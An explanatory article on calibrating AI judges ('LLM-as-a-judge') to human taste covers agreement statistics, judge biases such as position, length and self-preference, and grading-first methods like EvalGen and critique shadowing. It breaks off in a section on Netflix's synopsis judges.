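# Calibrating AI judges to human taste

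## What an AI judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks, or passes or fails the output of another system. That output may be a chatbot's reply, a summary, a short story or a research proposal, and it usually comes from another language model. Engineers usually call this approach "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use judges to compare versions of a product, researchers use them to score benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and developers use their verdicts to train other models. Reward models are closely related. They learn from preferences to give each response a single number, which developers use as the training signal for another model.

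Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice and first tested it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In their tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people on general chat questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

People use AI judges mostly for practical reasons. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no comparable check exists for a letter of condolence. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which helps little when many different answers would be good. People can judge such work, but this takes time and money. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, for about 3,000 votes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested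 five current general-purpose models as judges. They cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons and took three to six seconds for each, so 3,000 verdicts would cost about $1 to $22. Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They are cheaper still, by a factor of 37 at the median.

### What goes into a judge

A judge works from a prompt. Suppose a museum has a language model draft captions for its paintings and wants a second model to check them. The prompt might run like this:

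> Task. Read the caption below, written for a painting in a public museum, and decide whether the museum could hang it as it stands.
>
> Rubric. Pass a caption that gives a visitor with no training in art something to look for in the painting. Fail one that only praises the painting, or that contradicts the curator's notes.
>
> Context. Curator's notes: harbour at low tide, oil on canvas, 1884. The painter moved the left-hand mast, and the first one still shows faintly.
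>
> Examples. "A masterpiece of light and feeling": fail, nothing to look for. "Beside the left-hand mast, find the ghost of an earlier one": pass.
>
> Output format. One sentence giving the reason, then PASS or FAIL.
>
> Caption to judge. (The new caption goes here.)

The rubric is the set of written criteria, and the judge has to guess at anything the museum cares about but leaves out of it. The context supplies facts the judge would not otherwise have. Without the curator's notes, for example, it cannot tell a real second mast from an invented one.

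Zheng and colleagues measured what some of these parts contribute. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and was given it as a reference, the failures fell to three. Adding three worked examples of good judgements raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. They note that more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. But Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 collections of text that people had already rated, and found no systematic improvement from worked examples or from asking the model to reason step by step.

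The museum's judge sees one caption at a time, which is called single-output scoring. In pairwise comparison, it would see two captions for the same painting and pick the better one or declare a tie. Eugene Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, recommends single-output scoring for fairly objective matters, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. He recommends comparison for subjective ones, such as tone or persuasiveness, where it tends to give results that are more stable and closer to people's judgments. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 4,950 for a hundred. The winning caption also may not be good enough to display, since both may be bad. Single scores, for their part, are likely to shift when somebody replaces the judge model with a newer one.

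### Taste, and whose taste counts

Taste here means the ability to tell better from worse where no test or proof settles the matter. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* that such judgements can still have a standard, the joint verdict of qualified critics. These critics have good sense, an eye for fine detail, practice, and experience comparing works, and are free of prejudice. Hume also sets out and answers the rival view that taste is personal. On that view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers may respond differently to a poem without any of them being mistaken.

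Using experts' pooled verdicts as the reference for an AI judge follows Hume's approach and inherits its main difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, the approach is circular if good critics are defined as those who admire the best work. Choosing critics by Hume's five marks avoids the circularity but starts a regress, because somebody must first judge whether a critic's perception is fine enough. Hume also allowed for blameless differences in taste, such as a reader loving Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty. When two labellers disagree in this way, averaging their scores produces a number that describes neither person's taste.

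### Measuring agreement

To check a judge, a team compares its verdicts on a sample of outputs with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same outputs. Calibration means adjusting the judge, often by rewriting its prompt, until its verdicts match the human labels. Statisticians also use the word for stated probabilities that match observed frequencies. Lukassen and colleagues use it that way, and they found that a judge well calibrated in that sense was no less prone to bias. The final check needs a held-out set of labelled outputs that nobody used while building the judge, because a prompt tuned on fifty captions may work only for those fifty.

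The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to misread. Suppose a person and a judge each grade 100 outputs, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Person fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 outputs, so the agreement rate is 84%. But both pass 90% of everything they see, and two raters who did that at random would often coincide. They would both pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

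kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By the convention Yan gives, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, so 0.11 is poor. The kappa is this low because, as the table shows, the judge failed only two of the ten outputs that the person failed. A judge that passed every output without reading it would agree with the person 90% of the time, more often than this judge does, but its kappa would be zero.

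*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies that used judges on medical material, cites one with such a gap, where the agreement rate was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59 on the same data. But *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) warns that kappa is unstable, and uninformative alone, when nearly all ratings sit at one end of the scale. This happened when its two annotators rated a model's extracts from court judgments from one to five. Nearly all the extracts scored at the top, and the annotators gave identical ratings on 64% to 100% of items, depending on the criterion. When a sample has only a handful of failures, changing the ratings of one or two of them changes kappa a great deal. It is safer to also report the share of bad outputs the judge catches. Yan describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 recognised over 95% of summaries that were faithful to their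 source but only 30% to 60% of unfaithful ones, and a team that wants to stop bad summaries needs to know the second figure.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their rank order. Both range from −1 to 1. If a person gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give an essay the same score. This judge could be used to pick the best essay, but with a pass mark of 3 it would wrongly pass one of the four.

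Pairwise verdicts raise a similar problem, because people mostly collect them in order to build a ranking. The usual tool, the Bradley–Terry model, assigns each text a hidden strength and makes the chance that text *i* beats text *j* depend on the difference between their strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of *i* − strength of *j*))

When two items are equally strong, a person has a 50% chance of picking either one, so a "wrong" verdict on a near-tie is almost no evidence against the judge. When their strengths differ by 3, the person has a 95% chance of picking the stronger one, and a wrong verdict is a real error. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all picked the human's winner in exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. The resulting rankings were worse when more of the errors fell on pairs far apart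 in quality. Two judges with the same agreement rate can therefore differ a good deal in usefulness.

### People as the yardstick

Because people disagree with each other, the standard for a good judge isn't a fixed number but usually the human agreement level, which is how often qualified people agree on the same items. If two curators give the same verdict on 80% of captions, a judge that agrees with each of them on 80% has done as well as a third curator might. To reach 95%, it would have to reproduce the quirks of one curator's opinion.

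The MT-Bench result was persuasive because it compared GPT-4's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, on subjects from travel writing to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and asked both GPT-4 and human labellers to choose between them. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers on 85% of votes, and the labellers agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer.

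These numbers somewhat overstate both kinds of agreement because they leave out ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers were swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes and people agreed with each other on 63%, where random guessing would give 33%. A judge doesn't need superhuman taste to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each labeller independently gives the majority's answer 90% of the time. Two labellers then agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with each of them on 90%.

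Later work found lower agreement on specialist and subjective tasks. The models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested agreed with non-experts more than with experts, and mostly fell short of the human level. Li and colleagues report an agreement rate of 0.73 for mental-health counselling, compared with 0.89 for checking facts in hospital notes.

An AI judge's agreement with people can be interpreted only by comparing it with how well people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark with three AI judges, the judge of memorization reached a kappa of 0.77 with the pooled labels of five experts. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so the judge disagreed with the experts about as much as they disagreed among themselves. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which concerns how chatbots refuse requests, two annotators agreed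 closely on whether a reply was a refusal and whether it pointed to outside help (kappas of 0.85 and 0.89), but very little on whether it was psychologically well grounded or relevant (0.20 and 0.29). The judges also did worse on those last two criteria, but this is weak evidence against them because the annotators agreed so little. A team in this position would do better to clarify the criteria before changing the judge's prompt.

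Measured agreement also depends on how a team combines labels from different people. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on 51%.

Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. Five reviewers who checked only the eligibility rules would all pass the answer, though it would fail if they asked whether a citizen could act on it. Measurement specialists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures the right thing. Agreement statistics cover only reliability. Brocai and Becker note this problem in their own data, since teachers' ratings of how easy school texts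 are to understand don't measure what pupils understood.

Bavaresco and colleagues caution that a judge may also match its annotators because both share a bias. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, make the same point about judges that agree with one another. Their plan for checking the judges of a dental-hygiene coach therefore has experts grade without seeing the judges' scores. This precaution is sensible, because when Zheng and colleagues showed labellers a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the labellers were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. That may be so, but labels revised in this way are no longer an independent check on GPT-4.

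People's criteria change as they grade, which researchers call criteria drift, so human labels are less fixed than agreement calculations assume. Statistical methods can correct a judge's average score for its known errors, but any problems with the labels still affect the corrected score.

### Position, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors are systematic, and three kinds have had the most attention since 2023.

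Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to show every pair in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins twice, and call anything else a tie. This doubles the number of judgements. Putting the answers in random order instead takes only one judgement per pair, but relies on the errors cancelling out over many pairs.

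Position bias has since nearly vanished from ordinary language-model judges. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the options, beyond the number that change when the same prompt is sent again. This excess was at most 6 in 100 for their five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for their two judges from 2024. All eight typed decision models showed the bias, with an excess as high as 24 in 100, so it is still worth showing those models each pair in both orders.

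How much a flipped verdict matters depends on the pair. Brocai and Becker tested models on school texts that teachers had compared for difficulty. When the two texts in a pair were swapped, Google's small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano on 78%. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma flipped most often on near-ties. Many of its verdicts on clearly unequal pairs also changed after the swap, but its verdicts on those pairs were still enough for a reasonably good ranking. On this evidence, a high flip rate is a poor reason to reject a judge unless the flips occur on pairs that people find easy.

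Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers whether or not they are better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy before the original list, which made the answers longer without adding content. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Judges from 2026 tend to err in the opposite direction. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five judges too often stopped preferring the better of two answers once it was padded.

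Longer answers do still score higher in some settings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked one another's answers. A doubling in length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight. The two findings are compatible because padding adds no content, whereas a longer medical answer may cover more, and completeness was one of the five criteria in the rubric. The figure is also a correlation, as the study did not vary length experimentally.

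Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is the hardest of these biases to measure because the judge's own answer may be the best one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they did not draw a conclusion from these results. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes defining self-preference more strictly, as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over an equally inferior one from another model.

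Ansari and colleagues separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. They take the average place that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtract the place that its own model gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The raw win rate would have been misleading for Claude Opus 5, which ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rivals, because the other judges also put those answers first. Its excess was 0.97 places. The method cannot show who is right when a model and the other seven judges disagree, since all eight are models and the physicians' review is still incomplete.

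Showing pairs in both orders does not correct for length bias or self-preference. Hiding the authors' names does not eliminate self-preference either, since the average of 1.22 places comes from rankings in which the names were already hidden. Revealing them lowered the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can push a judge's verdicts in either direction. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which dilute each model's preference for its own work but do not reduce any preference that all the families share.

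## Writing the criteria by grading first: EvalGen and critique shadowing

The museum's prompt depended on somebody being able to say what makes a caption good before reading any captions, which people often can't do. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched practitioners write checks for a language model's output and found that grading the outputs changed their criteria. They noticed this effect, which they named criteria drift, while testing EvalGen, a tool they had built to help people write automatic checks and see how well the checks match their own judgement.

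### How EvalGen works

EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. The user starts with a prompt and a batch of its outputs. GPT-4 uses the prompt to suggest criteria in plain language, such as a length limit or a tone. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and decides whether code or a language model should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate pass-or-fail checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them all on the outputs.

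Meanwhile the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Each grade covers the whole output, so grading is quick, but a thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. EvalGen chooses outputs for the user to grade by alternating between those that look most and least likely to be bad, based on which checks they have failed. When Shankar and colleagues chose 16 outputs at random instead, the quality of the resulting checks varied a lot between trials. Once the user stops grading, EvalGen keeps, for each criterion, the candidate check that best matches the grades.

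Two quantities measure the match. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they fail. With several checks, an output counts as failed if any one of them fails it. Alignment combines the two as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

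Suppose a user grades 20 outputs and marks 8 of them bad. A check fails 6 of the 8 bad outputs and 3 of the 12 good ones:

coverage = 6/8 = 0.75

FFR = 3/12 = 0.25

alignment = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75

A check that passed every output or failed every output would have an alignment of zero. EvalGen can also cap the FFR, and the cap in the user study was 20%. Under that cap, a check could wrongly fail at most two of the 12 good outputs, so EvalGen would have rejected the check in this example. Adding checks can also raise the FFR. A second check that caught one more bad output but wrongly failed one more good one would raise coverage to 0.88 and the FFR to 0.33, and alignment would only rise from 0.75 to 0.76.

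Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria without consulting anyone. They used 84 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, which had to omit personal details, and 100 product descriptions for an online shop. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades and EvalGen only 16 per task, but the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves.

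| Task and system | Number of checks | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Medical summaries, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Human criteria gave equal or better alignment with about half as many checks. To keep bad reviews out of the product descriptions, SPADE wrote code that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen had a language model check that the description stayed positive. Neither system was reliable enough to run unsupervised, because the medical checks missed two thirds of the bad summaries and the product checks rejected 39% of the good descriptions.

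### How people's criteria changed

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who had built products on language models, including software engineers, start-up executives and consultants. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The supplied prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each in a sentence. Six participants began by asking GPT-4 to suggest criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking GPT-4 for suggestions, and two graded some outputs first.

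Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, but what they wanted changed as they graded. Some saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen and wanted a new criterion for it. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants required every entity to be a proper noun and at first marked any output that broke this rule as bad. After seeing more outputs, they wanted the rule to cover only most entities. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output bad to be consistent with earlier grades, not because it seemed bad.

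The instruction about hashtags was ambiguous. When a tweet contained #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike in the list at all, while another wanted Nike there without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which searched for the # character and suited only the one who wanted to keep Nike. Further grading would not have helped the other participant, because every candidate check used the same reading of the criterion.

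When asked afterwards whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low scores mainly to participants being unsure of their own criteria while grading.

People have to grade outputs to find the criteria that grading requires. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely in advance. They doubt that a few more hours would have settled them, because participants were adapting their criteria to what this particular model did. A different model or a reworded prompt would lead to different mistakes, which could call for new criteria. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as common errors turn up, and to courts, where new cases keep testing what a rule means.

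There is good evidence that criteria change early on. It is harder to tell from nine people and 40 minutes whether they ever settle, particularly as most of the participants were working on somebody else's task and may just have been learning it. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern among 12 practitioners who used a model to score emergency patients, essays, CVs or shopping results. The two research teams overlap, so the confirmation is only partly independent. The 2026 paper's system, Attune, reverses the usual order by comparing records in pairs, turning the comparisons into scores, and then deriving criteria that the user can edit.

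### Critique shadowing

Critique shadowing also starts with grading, but relies on one person's verdicts and written reasons. The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain described the method in 2024 in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, on hamel.dev, after helping more than 30 companies set up evaluations. The team first finds its principal domain expert, the person whose judgement matters most to the product. This might be a psychologist for a mental-health assistant or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Husain wants one expert, or two at most, because colleagues differ about what is acceptable and the judge needs a consistent standard.

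The team then collects varied examples of the product at work, inventing user requests where it has too few real ones. The expert passes or fails each example on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining why. Husain rejects scores from 1 to 5 because nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4, so the expert puts the finer points in the critique instead. In one of his examples, an assistant cancels a flight as the user asked and sends a confirmation. The expert passes it but notes in the critique that the assistant should have checked with the user before cancelling. Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until they stop revealing new kinds of failure. The team fixes any obvious faults in the product before building a judge to look for them.

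This is probably easier for an expert than writing a rubric from scratch. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. The teaching experts knew little about AI and struggled to design evaluation criteria. They also grew tired of repetitive tasks, a problem that critique shadowing doesn't solve.

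Published advice differs on whether the rubric should come first. In *Build an expert judge*, Chrome for Developers, Google's site for web programmers, recommends that experts define a strict rubric before they label anything. Husain and Shankar disagree in *AI Evals*, on hamel.dev, because reviewers busy checking a list can overlook problems that aren't on it. The EvalGen study supports reading examples first. One participant who had started with the criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand. Google's order probably does less harm than it might, because its experts later revise the rubric wherever they disagree.

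The expert's critiques next go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. Husain did this for Honeycomb, a software company whose Query Assistant turns a plain-English request into a database query. The prompt contained a description of the query language, some guidelines, and critiques from Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter. In one example, the request was for the slowest trace (the record of a single operation in a running system). The query looked up the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so it would have shown how the maximum changed over time instead of which trace was slowest. The critique explained this error, and the verdict was "bad". For each new query, the judge had to write a critique before giving a verdict.

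Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet with the requests, the queries, and the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own critiques and verdicts, which Husain used to improve the judge's prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. About half of the queries were bad, so the kappa was around 0.8. Husain gives no held-out result for this judge, so the agreement may partly reflect tuning to the queries Carter had reviewed.

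The examples in the prompt also affect how lenient the judge is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge given mostly accepted examples accepted too much, while one given mostly rejected examples did not reject too much. The second result rests on a single set of examples per dataset. Balancing the examples removed the excess acceptance, but the judge remained unreliable on individual items. A product that usually works produces far more passes than failures, so a team that copies its expert's critiques into the prompt without balancing them could end up with a lenient judge.

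### Reading the disagreements

A 90% agreement rate doesn't explain the disagreements in the other 10% of cases. Husain and Shankar recommend reading some of those cases by hand before using software to tune the prompt, because the problem may not be in the prompt.

Suppose the museum's curator reviews the captions that she and the judge graded differently. The judge passed "Notice how calm the water is", but she failed it because it would suit almost any picture of a harbour. Nothing in the rubric ruled that out, so the team adds a sentence that does. The judge failed another caption for naming the boat's owner, whom the curator's notes don't mention. The caption is right and the notes are incomplete, so the team adds the owner to the judge's context and leaves the rubric alone. The curator had missed a wrong date in a third caption, so she changes her own grade to a fail.

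After a few dozen of these, the team knows what kind of mistakes remain. A judge that differs from the curator only on captions she finds borderline herself is applying something close to her standard, but one that passes lively captions that contradict the notes is not. Both could have the same agreement rate, so the team needs to know which mistakes a judge makes before deciding whether to trust it.

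EvalGen's users liked a table that showed every check's verdict on all 100 outputs, including those they hadn't graded, and one said it "earns trust". However, all but one user looked mainly at the outputs that a check had failed. This helps to find false alarms but is unlikely to reveal bad outputs that passed, so a team should also read a sample of the passes.

The judge's written reasons make disagreements easier to diagnose, but they are weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. Chopra and colleagues warn that explanations that don't reflect what drove the score can lead people to trust a model too much. A team can test a stated reason by correcting the fault the judge named and running the judge again.

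Reading the judge's reasons can also change how the expert judges. Carter said that it made him realise "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". Husain counts this as a benefit, and it may well be one, but the expert may also drift towards the judge, as Zheng and colleagues' labellers sometimes did. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with a model's suggestions. The suggestions moved their labels towards the model's and made them more confident, but no faster. The model looked much better when scored against these labels than against labels from people working alone. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many true cases a model finds with how often the cases it flags are correct, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

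Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than a specialist with settled views, but the result still counts against one of the time-savers in Google's guide, having a model write the first labels and experts correct them. It is safer for the expert to label first and then read the judge's critique. It is also safer for the final test to use only labels the expert made without seeing the judge's.

### One expert and a few dozen items

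A judge tuned in this way may have overfit to the items in the spreadsheet or to one expert's habits. A held-out set protects well against overfitting to the items, but it offers almost no protection against overfitting to the expert.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, divide the expert's labels into three parts. Between 10% and 20% supply examples for the prompt, 40% to 45% are used to test each revision, and the rest are held back for a final test. Items in the second part never appear in the prompt, but they can't be reused for the final test because each revision responds to the judge's mistakes on them. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the two larger parts where possible.

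The final test can catch a judge that does worse on new items than on those used to tune its prompt. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to score how faithfully generated sentences kept to the supplied facts. They tuned a prompt on 540 items they had labelled themselves, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, fell from 0.56 on those items to 0.35 on 108 held-out items. Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt, so they used it instead.

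The choice of judge affected their results. They wanted to know whether models write less faithfully when the supplied facts are false. False facts lowered scores by 0.18 points on a five-point scale when DeepSeek was the judge, but by only 0.05 when Kimi was. The held-out kappa had already shown that DeepSeek was unreliable, but only the comparison with a second judge showed how much this would have distorted the answer.

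Held-out sets are often too small to measure a judge's accuracy precisely. If the final set contains 40 failures and the judge catches 32, its measured coverage is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%. Google's guide suggests a final test on only 15 to 20 items. A judge that agrees with the expert on 75% of outputs overall would match the expert on at least 18 of 20 items about one time in eleven.

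Labeling more items won't reveal a bias that runs through all of the curator's labels. If she dislikes exclamation marks, the judge may learn to fail captions that contain them, and her held-out labels will mark those failures as correct. Google's guide accepts a single expert as a start but warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the items a week later without looking at the earlier labels. This would expose inconsistency, but a team needs a second expert or evidence from users to find a steady bias.

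Husain accepts this limitation, arguing that a team can't please everyone and that the principal expert is the one it has to satisfy. That seems reasonable when the expert owns the decision, as a curator does with captions. It is less convincing when a founder stands in for the company's customers, and Husain advises teams that rely on their leaders this way to check the leaders' assumptions regularly against user feedback.

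Criteria drift can also make the held-out labels out of date. If an expert labels the set in the first week and relaxes a rule in the second, the judge will lose points on the final test for following the newer rule. The expert then has to relabel the affected items, again without seeing the judge's verdicts. Standards can also keep changing after the test. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found that the gains from tuning to researchers' first ratings disappeared once the analysis allowed for changes in the researchers' standards. Husain repeats the human review whenever the model behind the product is updated, because a held-out set drawn from the old model's outputs can't contain the new model's mistakes.

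## Judging show descriptions at Netflix

Critique shadowing suits a product where one expert's standard is enough, but Netflix had a team of writers who disagreed with one another and far more text than they could read. It hosts hundreds of thousands of synopses, the short descriptions that help viewers decide what to watch, usually with several versions for each show. *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Gabriela Alessio, Cameron Taylor and Cameron R. Wolfe (Netflix TechBlog, 2026), describes the judge they built to evaluate these synopses. The judge checks tone, clarity, precision and factuality, and agrees with Netflix's creative writers at least 85% of the time.

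### Settling what the rubric means

Three expert writers first scored each of about 1,000 synopses against part of Netflix's house rubric and explained their scores. They often disagreed about individual synopses. Netflix then held calibration rounds to bring the writers' scores into line with one another before any AI judge was checked against them. In each round, the writers scored about 50 synopses, and Netflix used their disagreements to revise the guidelines.

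Three changes did the most to help writers agree. They gave a pass or a fail instead of a score from 1 to 4, they could look up past examples, and they had a searchable list of common errors. After eight rounds they agreed about 80% of the time. Part of the improvement is automatic, because writers agree by chance more often with two options than with four. But they also had to settle what counted as a failure, which the four-point scale had let them avoid.

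Netflix next built a reference set of about 600 synopses, called the golden set. Several writers scored each synopsis, a language model applied the rubric to combine their scores into one label per criterion, and the writers reviewed the cases where they had disagreed widely. This makes the labels steadier but less independent of the judge, because a language model settled the milder disagreements and a judge that runs on a similar model may read the rubric the same way.

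### One judge per criterion

A single prompt that covered every criterion performed poorly, so Netflix gave each criterion its own judge, all using the same language model. Each prompt contains the facts about the show and a summary of the guidelines needed for that criterion. The judge writes an explanation, then gives a pass or a fail. Netflix used software to propose prompts and test them on about 300 synopses, then refined the best ones by hand. The resulting prompts worked well for precision but badly for clarity.

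Many of the remaining errors came from poor reasoning about subjective cases. When Netflix let the tone judge write more before its verdict, accuracy rose noticeably from short to medium explanations and only slightly from medium to long. The creative staff needed explanations they could read quickly, so the judge reasons at whatever length it needs, then writes a short summary before giving its verdict. With this format, the tone judge's accuracy rose from 86.55% to 87.85%. That is a net gain of about eight correct verdicts on 600 synopses, which could be chance, so readability is the better argument for the format.

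Netflix also had the tone and clarity judges assess each synopsis five times and took the majority verdict, which made both more accurate. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a particular synopsis 70% of the time. The majority of five independent verdicts is then right 84% of the time. If the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 16% of the time, so repetition makes a judge worse on the synopses it usually gets wrong. Repetition changes nothing if the judge always gives the same verdict. This is what happened with the precision judge, which wrote short explanations and rarely changed its verdict.

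Factuality needed a different design, because plots have to be checked against a script or plot summary, and awards against a list of awards. Netflix split the work between four agents, each judging one narrow aspect with its own source material. They cover the plot, the cast and crew, awards, and basic data such as genre, location and release date. Suppose a synopsis reads "an award-winning thriller set in Lisbon". If the show is a thriller set in Lisbon but received only nominations, the awards agent fails the synopsis and the other three pass it. A single failure fails the whole synopsis, and another model merges the four explanations into one.

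The agents made the factuality judge much more accurate than a single prompt did. But a synopsis fails if any one agent fails it, so using several agents raises the false failure rate, as adding checks did in EvalGen. If each agent wrongly failed 3% of accurate synopses, and their mistakes were independent, the four together would wrongly fail about 11%.

Netflix also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At their highest setting they beat the standard model on tone, but by too little to justify the cost. A summary of a later post, in thenote.app's *Netflix TechBlog*, describes a fact-checking service that uses a reasoning model. It lists the high cost of having the model read long documents as one of the service's limitations.

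### What the 85% is measured on

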